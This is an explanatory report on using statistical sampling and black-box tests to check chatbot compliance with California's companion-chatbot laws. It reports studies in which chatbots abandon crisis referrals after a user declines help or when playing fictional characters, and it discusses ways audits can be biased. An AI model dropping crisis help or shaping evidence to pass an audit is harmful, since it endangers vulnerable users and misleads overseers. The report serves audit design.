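# Statistical sampling and black-box testing as compliance evidence for conversational AI

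## What a regulator has to verify, and the evidence available

Compliance testing for conversational AI checks whether a chatbot service follows the rules set by law or a regulator. These rules may cover what the chatbot writes, how it responds to a user in danger, what it shows to children, and what the company stores. Inspectors of food or car engines examine a few units, but inspectors of a chatbot have to examine a stream of private conversations, no two of them alike.

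A popular service holds millions of conversations a day. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, had over 20 million monthly users by 2024 (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*). One experiment in *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) copied the descriptions of characters on that platform that each had more than 100 million chat interactions. No regulator has the staff to read conversations on that scale, and most users would not want a regulator reading theirs.

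The replies also vary from run to run, because language models pick their words partly by chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much this affects safety decisions. Four small open models each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, under different randomness settings, and another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. With randomness set to zero, 5 to 12 per cent of requests still got mixed labels, though some of that was error by the labelling model. Labels were most stable for requests about self-harm, but there were only 15 of them. Large commercial models may well be more stable. Still, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reviews studies in medicine, education and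 professional testing that also found answers vary when the prompt, the model and its settings stay the same. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, and the rule applies to both.

### The duties in California's SB 243

California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026 (JD Supra, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*), is a useful running example. The statute (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. An "operator" is anyone who makes such a chatbot platform available to users in the state.

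| Duty of the operator | Where a breach would show |
|---|---|
| Notify users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human | The user's screen, and the replies that could mislead |
| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | The whole conversation |
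| Tell known minors that they are talking to an AI | The user's screen |
| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | A timed session |
| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for known minors, or telling them to engage in such conduct | Single replies |
| Publish the protocol, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | The website and the app |
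| From July 2027, report the yearly number of crisis referrals, with no personal information about users | The report itself |

Some of this wording is hard to test. Levi, McTigue and Slawe point out in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* that the law does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test.

A second act, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", deletes the duties towards known minors and replaces them with a longer list of child-safety duties. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives no separate start date for the deletion, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. The replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027.

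### Sorting rules by what shows a breach

Some rules concern a single reply, and these are the easiest to test in bulk. Adam's Law, for example, requires an operator to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". One sentence is enough to show that the chatbot made such a claim, so a checker hardly needs the rest of the conversation.

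Compliance with a crisis-referral rule has to be checked across the whole conversation. The duty arises only once the user has expressed suicidal thoughts, so the checker has to read the user's messages as well as the chatbot's. The chatbot's behaviour after the referral may matter as much as the referral itself. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every offer of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot recommended help in its first reply in 99.7 per cent of the conversations, so an inspector who read only first replies would have rated all 17 as practically equal. Their later replies differed widely. The least persistent chatbot almost always stopped recommending help at the first refusal, while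 the most persistent was usually still recommending it after the tenth.

Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do when a user refuses a referral, so it is unclear whether giving up early breaks the law.

User pressure can change other behaviour too. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), 17 of 18 chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence when simulated teenagers declined help, by 17.6 percentage points on average. A "teen-aware" prompt cut that increase to 1.6 points. Without the prompt, the failure rate across all safety criteria rose only from 19.9 to 23.7 per cent, so the need to test long conversations depends a good deal on which rule is being checked.

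A third group of rules prescribes a procedure. SB 243, for example, requires a three-hour reminder whatever the conversation is about. An investigator can open an account as a minor, keep a session going for a little over three hours and see whether the notice appears. If an ordinary timer triggers the notice, a few such sessions on each version of the app may be enough, since a timer does not vary as a language model does. But the duty covers only users whom the operator *knows* to be minors, so the investigator also has to establish what the operator knew about the account.

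Compliance with storage rules is the hardest to observe from outside. If a rule bars a service from keeping personal details that users reveal, an investigator can tell the chatbot an invented fact and ask about it the next day. If the chatbot repeats the fact, the service kept it, but if it doesn't, the fact may still be in a database that the chatbot never accesses. SB 243 has no such rule for conversations. Adam's Law comes closer by requiring operators to turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for child users.

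### Four kinds of evidence

**Retained logs** are records of users' conversations that the operator keeps after the conversations end. Under Adam's Law, for example, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must preserve, for at least three years, the records that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. An investigator can then read what the chatbot wrote to that child. The great strength of logs is that they record conversations that took place with no inspector in view. However, the operator controls what goes into the log and what stays there. Logs also put at risk the privacy of every recorded user and of the relatives and friends they talked about.

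Full logs would make a regulator's work easy, because staff could search for every conversation that mentioned suicide, count the missing referrals, and return to the records months later when a complaint came in. But the logs would also hold confessions, diagnoses and family quarrels from millions of people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with any breach, so ordering companies to keep them would create a new risk to the users the regulator is trying to protect. Privacy law also restricts such logging through data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may hold only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. Limits apply even in emergencies. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which examines how AI companies report users to the authorities, draws on US rules that confine emergency disclosures to the minimum necessary,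 or to communications about the emergency.

**A random sample of live traffic**, meaning real users' conversations with the service, reduces that risk without removing it. Suppose a service holds ten million conversations in a month. An auditor has a computer pick 300 at random, and a judge (the person or model that decides whether a conversation broke the rule) reads only those, so the review exposes 300 private conversations instead of ten million. Users still control what they say, and their behaviour is real. Whoever runs the draw controls which conversations the judge sees, so a regulator will want to know who ran it.

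Sampling can easily miss rare events. If 5,000 of the ten million conversations (one in 2,000) involve a user in a suicidal crisis, a sample of 300 will most likely contain none and so provide no evidence about crisis referrals.

**A mystery-shopper test** gets round this by creating the situation. An investigator, or software acting for one, talks to the service as an ordinary user would. Singapore's regulator for media and digital services, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, used this method with the research organisation FAR.AI. Liao and colleagues built six personas, among them a teenage girl and an elderly widow, each at two stages of suicidal crisis. A language model played the personas in 960 conversations of 20 turns, through the public interfaces of Character.AI, Replika and four general-purpose chatbots. The companies did not have to take part, and the data included no real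 user's words. The method is limited because the investigator controls the user's side of the conversation. The results cover only these six personas, and real users in crisis may write quite differently.

**A probe suite** is a prepared set of test prompts or scripted conversations that a tester runs in bulk. Benson and colleagues wrote 840 short statements covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, with five wordings of each. They gave the statements to eight language models and counted how often the models referred the user to a professional or a helpline. Because every model got the same prompts, the team could change one thing at a time. When they told the models to play a fictional character, referrals fell for all eight, and by more than half for most. This is worrying for services built around such characters.

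Mystery-shopper tests and probe suites are both black-box tests, meaning the tester sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. The tester controls every word of the user's side, and if the prompts are invented, nobody's privacy is involved. The drawback is that the system tested may differ from the product people use. Benson and colleagues and Nepal and colleagues both tested models directly, and Nepal and colleagues warn that consumer apps may add instructions and safety layers that change behaviour.

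### Violation rates, samples and confidence

Since replies vary, the useful question about a service is usually how often it breaks a rule. The violation rate is the share of conversations, in a stated population and period, that break a stated rule. The population is the full set of conversations that the claim is about, and choosing a different one can change the rate greatly. If a service has ten million conversations a month, 5,000 of them with users in crisis, and the chatbot fails to refer 500 of those users, the violation rate is 0.005 per cent among all conversations and 10 per cent among crisis conversations. Both figures are correct, but an operator will prefer to quote the lower one.

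The wording of the rule matters as much, because the same transcripts give a much higher violation rate under a rule that bans any harmful behaviour than under one that bans only repeated harmful behaviour. In the Singapore test, 46.7 per cent of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one harmful behaviour, but only 10 per cent contained five or more instances.

SB 243's yearly report gives the number of referrals but not the number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts, so a regulator can't calculate a referral rate. Forty thousand referrals would be a good record if 41,000 users had expressed such thoughts, but a terrible one if 400,000 had. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes requirements to report how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and to undergo regular independent audits. The final text includes neither requirement, and the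 detection count would still have left out cases the operator missed. The law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but the Daily Journal observes that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

To estimate a breach rate without reading every conversation, an auditor needs a random sample. In the simplest case, every conversation has the same chance of being selected. Complaints and press reports can prove that breaches happen but not how common they are, because people complain about the bad conversations.

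Confidence describes how well a test guards against a sample that looks better than the system really is by chance. Suppose the 300 conversations contain no breach. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1 per cent, because if the true rate were any higher, a sample with no breaches would turn up less than one time in twenty. One per cent of ten million conversations is 100,000, so this result is still compatible with about 100,000 breaches a month. Confidence doesn't account for other errors, such as a judge misreading conversations or a sample drawn from the wrong population, which can invalidate the result at any confidence level.

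Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on the tolerance, the highest violation rate at which a service still counts as compliant. A test can err by passing a non-compliant service (a false pass) or failing a compliant one (a false fail). SB 243 sets no tolerance. It requires a "protocol" and "reasonable measures", and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that it is unclear how effective the safeguards must be to comply. A regulator therefore has to choose a tolerance before testing compliance with such a law. An injured user can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but a low violation rate across the service does not show what the chatbot wrote to that user.

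## Stating the claim and choosing the sample size

Nobody can test SB 243's crisis-referral duty on a sample as it stands, because it leaves open which conversations count, how soon the referral must come and how many misses are too many. A testable version fills in seven blanks:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation |
| Population | All conversations with users in California in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts |
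| Period | November 2026 |
| Breach | The chatbot's next reply does not name a crisis service |
| Tolerance | 1 per cent |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |
| Burden of proof | The operator must show that the rate is below the tolerance |

### Unit, population and period

Environmental inspectors have long worked this way. Planning guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2006) gives the example of a swimming beach. The unit is one litre of water, the population is all the water that swimmers could reach in the public section, and the period runs from 7am to 7pm each day between 24 April and 15 September. The units must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole population. Dividing chatbot use into such units takes some thought. If a user returns the next morning and continues in the same chat window, the regulator must decide whether that is one conversation or two.

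The choice of unit, like the choice of population, can change the violation rate enormously. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in one reply out of 1,000, and the breaches occur at random. A conversation of 20 replies then has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a breach, and a user who has 30 such conversations in a month has a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Results that mix units are hard to use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's report on an old model, Claude 2. The company ran 328 test prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. Users receive individual responses, but the report does not give the number of harmful ones, so readers cannot work out how often a user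 would have received one.

### Breach and tolerance

The definition of a breach also has to cover awkward cases, for which financial auditors have settled rules. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), issued by Ireland's accounting supervisor, IAASA, an auditor who picks a properly cancelled cheque replaces it with another item. If the paperwork for an item is missing and the auditor can't check it any other way, the item counts as a failure. The same approach would suit chatbots. A conversation in which the "suicidal" user turns out to be quoting a song would drop out, while one that the operator cannot produce would count as a breach, so that operators can't improve their results by losing records.

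The tolerance is harder to set, because the law rarely supplies one. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major AI framework, including the EU AI Act, quantifies acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set the number before testing starts, because it is a value judgement that engineers cannot make for everyone else. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. A system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the published tolerance. Publishing the tolerance before testing also stops either side from picking a number that suits the result.

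Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, suggest a way to set a target pass rate when a law asks only for "appropriate levels" of robustness. The company takes the pass rate it claimed in its own technical documents and subtracts a stated allowance for decline. The result may not fall below a floor based on published benchmarks. The company records all three figures with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. However, a company with modest claims gets a modest target, so the method depends heavily on where the floor is set.

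### Who has to prove what

Suppose a judge reads 100 conversations and finds two breaches, and the tolerance is 1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound on the violation rate is about 0.4 per cent and the upper bound is about 6.2 per cent. Because the tolerance lies between these bounds, a regulator who has to prove that the service is over it would lose, and so would an operator who has to prove that the service is under it.

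Finding no proof of a breach is very different from proving that the breach rate is below the tolerance. Small samples favour whichever party does not carry the burden of proof. A chatbot that breaks a rule in 10 per cent of conversations still has a 12 per cent chance of showing no breaches in a sample of 20. An operator that the law presumes compliant therefore has an incentive to prefer a test of that size.

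EPA calls the presumption the "baseline condition". Regulations sometimes set it, as in groundwater monitoring at hazardous-waste facilities, where the baseline is that levels are normal. Where they don't, EPA advises planners to ask which mistake would do more harm and choose the baseline that guards against it. For crisis referrals, this suggests presuming that the system is noncompliant until the operator shows otherwise, since a false pass may leave people without help, while a false fail mostly means more testing for the company. A regulator that wants to impose a fine may instead have to prove noncompliance.

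### What a clean sample proves

Many compliance tests end with no breaches at all, and the calculation for that case is short. Let p be the true violation rate. A randomly chosen conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean sample becomes less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound, U, is the rate at which the chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

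(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for samples larger than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies the exact formula to a service with ten million conversations a day.

| Clean conversations, no breaches | Upper bound on violation rate | Breaches a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
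| 50 | 5.8% | about 580,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | about 100 |

Lowering the bound on the breach rate tenfold requires sampling ten times as many conversations. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, a bound of 0.1 per cent still allows up to 10,000 breaches a day. That may be tolerable for a missing notice that the chatbot is an AI, but it would be hard to defend for sexual messages to children.

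The same formula is also used to test other automated systems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses it to decide when software may process financial documents without a human check. The software qualifies only if the upper bound is below a rate that the process owner has chosen. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 attempts at turning plain-language descriptions into engineering models. The failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, and this bound covers only the mixture of prompts and four AI models tested.

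No sample can prove that a service never breaks a rule. If a service holds ten million conversations in a day and breaks the rule in one of them, an auditor who reads 300,000 at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. Reading all ten million would show whether the service broke the rule that day, if the judge made no mistakes, but not whether it will do so the next day. Medicine has had this problem for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in 1983, with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. A law can still prohibit every violation, but a sampling test needs a tolerance above zero, because otherwise no service could pass.

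Levy and Perl's main example shows how a strict tolerance can make testing impractical. They apply aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours to an emergency-braking system for cars. With no failures allowed, proving a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion tests, which equals 300 days of conversations on the service that handles ten million a day. At 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, the general formula they suggest for planning, would require about two quintillion tests, compared with 4.6 billion under the exact formula.

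Clean results have some value as evidence, which Kaur calculates by comparing how likely they are at two possible failure rates. If the dispute is whether a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of prompts or 0.5 per cent, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a run with one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the dispute is between 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it hardly helps. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59 per cent of the time.

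### When the sample contains breaches

With k breaches in n conversations, the usual exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. It extends the reasoning for a clean sample. The upper bound U is the rate at which a sample with k breaches or fewer would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

P(k or fewer breaches in n, if the rate is U) = 0.05

Software solves this from the binomial distribution, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For 3 breaches in 300 conversations, the observed rate is 1 per cent and the upper bound is 2.6 per cent. A two-sided interval, which also gives a lower limit, allows a 2.5 per cent error probability on each side and runs from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

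The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs only a calculator. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It runs from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent for the same 3 breaches in 300. The cruder textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), runs from −0.1 to 2.1 per cent, although a violation rate can't be negative. With no breaches, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known with certainty.

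For a pass-or-fail decision, Clopper-Pearson is safer because its false-pass rate never exceeds the stated 5 per cent. Wilson is accurate on average but can fall short in particular cases, including clean samples. Its one-sided version would let a service meet a 1 per cent tolerance after 268 clean conversations instead of 299, and a service with a true rate of 1 per cent would pass 6.8 per cent of the time. Wilson works well for describing a rate in a report. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are rare, the sample often contains none, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero and the interval can't show that the problem exists.

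A regulator that tests several rules at once has to allow for the extra chances of error. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proves that the upper bounds for each rule add up, and so do the shortfalls from 100 per cent confidence. Five separate rules, each with a bound of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, give a bound of 5 per cent on breaking any of them, at only 75 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence overall, the auditor can test each rule at 99 per cent, which takes 459 clean conversations per rule instead of 299. If the judge can check the same conversations against all five rules, the auditor can instead count a breach of any rule as a breach, and 299 clean conversations then give a 1 per cent bound on all five together at 95 per cent confidence.

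### Allowing a few breaches

A test that allows no breaches can fail a service whose breach rate is well within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 per cent and the service's true rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one breach in 299 conversations, and so of failing the test, is still 1 − 0.999^299, or about 26 per cent.

Acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, deals with this by fixing in advance the number of tests, n, and the maximum number of breaches allowed, c. Allowing one breach while keeping the false-pass risk at 5 per cent raises the sample from 299 tests to 473, but the excellent service then fails only 8 per cent of the time.

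| Plan | Service at 1% passes | Service at 0.5% fails | Service at 0.1% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 tests, no breaches allowed | 5% | 78% | 26% |
| 473 tests, one allowed | 5% | 68% | 8% |
| 628 tests, two allowed | 5% | 61% | 3% |

The column for 0.5 per cent shows a weakness in all three plans, because a service at that rate complies with a 1 per cent tolerance but usually fails the test. EPA calls the range next to the limit, where the result is too close to call, the "gray region". Planners have to decide how wide a gray region to accept, and narrowing it takes more samples. An operator that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to keep its rate well below the tolerance, and a regulator should probably tell it so.

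For environmental data, EPA recommends starting from a 1 per cent limit on both kinds of error and relaxing it only for documented reasons. Applying that limit to the same two breach rates, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, would require 1,157 conversations, with at most four breaches allowed for a pass. EPA notes that its Superfund programme for contaminated land suggests starting values of 5 and 20 per cent, so the figures depend on the stakes even within one agency. IAASA treats the two errors unequally because auditors worry mainly about a false pass, which leads to a wrong opinion on the accounts, while a false fail usually just leads to more work.

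A regulator may also want to know whether an operator's fix has worked, which requires a larger sample. Kaur calculates that a regulator would need about 3,679 prompts on each version, old and new, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

### The number sampled and the share sampled

The share of the total that a sample covers is nearly always the wrong measure of its strength, though people often use it. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of conversations break a rule, with no breaches in the sample, an auditor needs about 295 conversations if the service holds 12,000, and 299 if it holds ten million. The share falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent, but the evidence is equally good because, at a given breach rate, each random draw has the same chance of finding a breach whether the population is large or huge. For large populations,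 IAASA lists population size as having "little, if any, effect on sample size".

The total number of conversations affects the required sample size only when the sample is a large share of that total. With 1,000 conversations, a sample of about 258 is enough. These calculations assume that every conversation has the same chance of selection. Samples that deliberately favour risky conversations need to be weighted.

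The share of replies reviewed can mislead, as a case in Paul and Nandy shows. They audited a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day. The company's staff reviewed 50 of the replies, or 0.4 per cent. Paul and Nandy's software calculated the review rate needed to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality at 95 per cent confidence, and flagged 0.4 per cent as far too low.

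Whether that verdict is right depends on what "detect a 5 per cent deviation" means. If 5 per cent of replies are bad and the staff want a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, they need 59 replies. Their 50 give a 92 per cent chance, just short of that. If they want to estimate the share of bad replies to within 5 percentage points, they need up to 373 on a day with 12,000 replies, so 50 is far too few. Paul and Nandy's account of the finding gives the percentage but not the required sample size, so a reader can't tell which meaning they intended.

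The period over which replies are sampled also matters. In the same audit, the chatbot's rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent over six weeks. If live replies went wrong equally often, a day's sample of 50 would contain about two bad replies before the change and three or four after it, too small a difference to detect. A week's sample of 350 would contain about 11 before and 25 after, which is hard to attribute to chance. Reviewing 50 replies a day therefore works better as a weekly check than as a daily one. If a month's review of 1,500 replies found no bad ones, the upper bound on that month's rate of bad replies would be 0.2 per cent.

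### Tests that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Chatbot tests often break this assumption. Twenty conversations with the same user resemble each other, and so do five wordings of the same question. If the chatbot handles one wording well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the extra wordings add less information than the same number of independent tests would.

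The usual measure of the loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of tests in a group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur gives an example with groups of 25 and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, even though the similarity within groups is mild.

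Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which expects a whole number of independent tests. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own violation rate and lets those rates vary. The two can differ a good deal. The probe suite that Benson and colleagues built has 840 statements, in 168 groups of five wordings. Suppose a chatbot answered all 840 correctly:

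| Assumption about the five wordings | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.36% |
| Fairly alike (ρ = 0.5), beta-binomial model | 0.8% |
| Fairly alike (ρ = 0.5), effective sample size of 280 in the exact formula | 1.1% |
| Always the same result (ρ = 1), so 168 tests | 1.8% |

The auditor also can't estimate ρ from a run with no breaches, because there is no evidence of whether breaches cluster. The auditor has to take ρ from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

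The extreme case is a skilled tester who tries to break the chatbot and adapts each message to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole attempt as one test, even if it runs to a hundred messages. A second independent test requires a different person to start again, with nothing carried over from the first.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Extending a sample after a failed test gives a service another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an auditor plans 299 conversations with no breaches allowed, and finds one. The operator asks to extend the sample to 473 conversations, where one breach would still meet the 1 per cent tolerance, and if that fails, to 628, where two would. Each plan on its own gives a service with a true breach rate of 1 per cent a 5 per cent chance of passing. Allowing the second plan after the first fails raises that chance to 7.6 per cent, and allowing the third raises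 it to 9.3 per cent. Complete retests raise it further, and ten attempts at the 299-conversation test would give the same service a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once.

A tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every new result, and stops as soon as the test is significant, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues describe this known problem in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

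One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide the 5 per cent risk between them. With two looks, an auditor can allow 2.5 per cent for each. The service passes if the first 368 conversations are clean, or if the first 555 contain at most one breach. The combined false-pass risk stays below 5 per cent, but the audit needs a larger sample.

Another remedy lets the auditor check the results after every conversation and stop at any time. The auditor keeps a score that measures how much better the results fit a violation rate of 0.1 per cent than one of 1 per cent. The score starts at 1. Each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The service passes when the score reaches 20.

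If the true rate is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1, which is exactly 1. The auditor's bets are then fair, and if the true rate is higher they are worse than fair. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair or worse bets and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, whenever they stop. So a service at or above the tolerance has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever passing. The score comes from a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Statisticians now call such scores e-processes, and call tests that allow stopping at any moment "anytime-valid".

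The extra testing is modest. A run with no breaches passes after 332 conversations instead of 299, and each breach adds about 255. A service with a true breach rate of 0.1 per cent would pass after about 445 conversations on average.

If the plan allows no breaches, testers can check the results as often as they like without a statistical correction. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an audit that checks whether extra training has made an AI model less reliable on related questions. The ordinary bound for a clean run holds at every check. A clean run of 400 has to begin with a clean run of 299, so the later checks give a bad service no new chance to pass.

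### Auditors who choose the next test as they go

In practice, investigators also follow leads. If a chatbot responds well to an open statement of suicidal intent but poorly to slang, a sensible investigator tries more slang. In a May 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues ask what such an audit can prove when the auditor chooses both the next test and when to stop. They use two hypotheses. The first, which favors the model, is that there is no sizeable group of inputs on which it performs below a set threshold. The second, which favors the auditor, is that the auditor's strategy will find such a group within a fixed number of tests. Each hypothesis is rejected when the betting score against it reaches 20.

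Proving failure can take very few answers. One experiment used a set of difficult science questions and a simulated system that did badly on advanced chemistry. In the quickest cases, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 answers. Chatbot audits would be similar. If the tolerance for a group of conversations is 1 per cent and two of the first ten contain a breach, a system within that tolerance would produce a result that bad less than once in 200 tries.

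Auditors can't declare a pass early in the same way. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than guesswork at declaring a pass before the auditor has used the agreed budget, because the next question might reveal a weak spot. A pass also depends on who ran the audit. In the same experiment, auditors who followed fixed plans often missed the chemistry problem and passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues call those passes mathematically correct but easy to mistake for proof that the system is sound.

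An adaptive audit also doesn't estimate the violation rate across the service, because the auditor deliberately looks for violations. An investigator who wants both to find violations and to estimate their rate has to keep the search separate from the count. In their audit, Wang and colleagues first search many rewordings of a question for a failure, and if they find none, they draw new rewordings for the statistical test. Similarly, a regulator who suspects that slang leads to violations could choose conversations containing slang as the population, then draw new conversations from it and exclude the ones that prompted the suspicion from the count.

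## Drawing a random sample of live conversations

A search for weak spots can prove that a chatbot breaks a rule, but showing how often it does so with real users requires a random sample of live conversations. The process has six steps: listing the conversations, choosing the unit to sample, drawing the sample, reviewing it, estimating the rate and reporting the result. A company can bias the result at every step, often without meaning to.

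### Listing the conversations

An auditor draws the sample from a list called the sampling frame. It should contain every conversation in the population, with an identification number, a time and a channel, but it doesn't need the text. The difficult cases are conversations outside the app's ordinary chat history, such as voice conversations, deleted chats and temporary chats that the app doesn't save. They also include messages that other companies' software sends to the same models through a connection called an API. Some of this API traffic leaves no text behind. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that OpenAI will offer eligible API customers "zero data retention" on its most advanced models.

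An engineer who has to supply "all conversations" may innocently use a database that leaves out deleted chats. If people tend to delete their most painful conversations, the rest will make the service look safer than it is. Suppose the database omits 10 per cent of conversations, and 1 per cent of the omitted ones break the rule, against 0.1 per cent of the others. The true violation rate is 0.19 per cent, nearly twice the rate expected in a sample from the database.

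To find such gaps, the auditor can compare the list with counts that the company keeps for other reasons, such as server requests or bills to API customers. The auditor can also have investigators hold 100 chats across all the channels, delete some, and check whether all 100 are in the list. If they are, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the list omits less than 3 per cent of conversations like these. If missing conversations count as breaches, a list that omits 2 per cent can't support an upper bound below 2 per cent on the breach rate.

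### Choosing what to draw

The sampling unit may be a message, a conversation or a user, and the auditor has to sample by that same unit. Picking messages at random and reading the conversation around each one favours long conversations, because one with 200 messages is 20 times as likely to be picked as one with ten. If the chatbot's safeguards weaken over a long conversation, the estimated violation rate will be too high. The auditor can detect this bias by comparing the average conversation length in the sample with the average in the full list, and correct it by dividing each conversation's weight by the number of messages in it.

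A company can also lower its violation rate by splitting long conversations into several short ones, since most of the pieces will contain no violations. Splitting shows up as a jump in the number of conversations without a matching rise in messages.

### Making the draw

The auditor should control the random choice, and the company should commit to its list beforehand:

1. The company completes the list and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry.
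2. The auditor picks a random number, for example by rolling dice in front of witnesses.
3. A published program turns that number into a selection, and either side can run it again to check.

The list should be fixed before the random number is drawn, because a company that knew the number first could arrange the list so that awkward conversations weren't selected. A company that ran the draw in private could also repeat it until it got a result it liked. If the list includes a hash of each conversation's text, the company can't edit a conversation after learning that the auditor has selected it.

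Careless sampling is probably more common than deliberately biased sampling. Staff may take the first 300 conversations of the working day, which leaves out the night. Comparing the sample with known facts about the population can help to expose this. If 30 per cent of conversations take place at night, a random sample of 300 should contain about 90 of them, and fewer than one in 5,000 such samples would contain 60 or fewer.

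### Reviewing, estimating and reporting

Some reviews are always unfinished when the estimate is due. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a 2019 account of how YouTube measured rule-breaking videos, Liu warns that violations may take longer to confirm because they need extra checks, in which case an estimate based only on finished reviews would be too low. A company could exploit this by leaving awkward cases pending. Suppose an auditor draws 300 conversations and finds 290 clean, with ten still pending. Ignoring the ten gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the violation rate, while counting them as violations gives 5.6 per cent. The report should therefore include the number of unfinished reviews.

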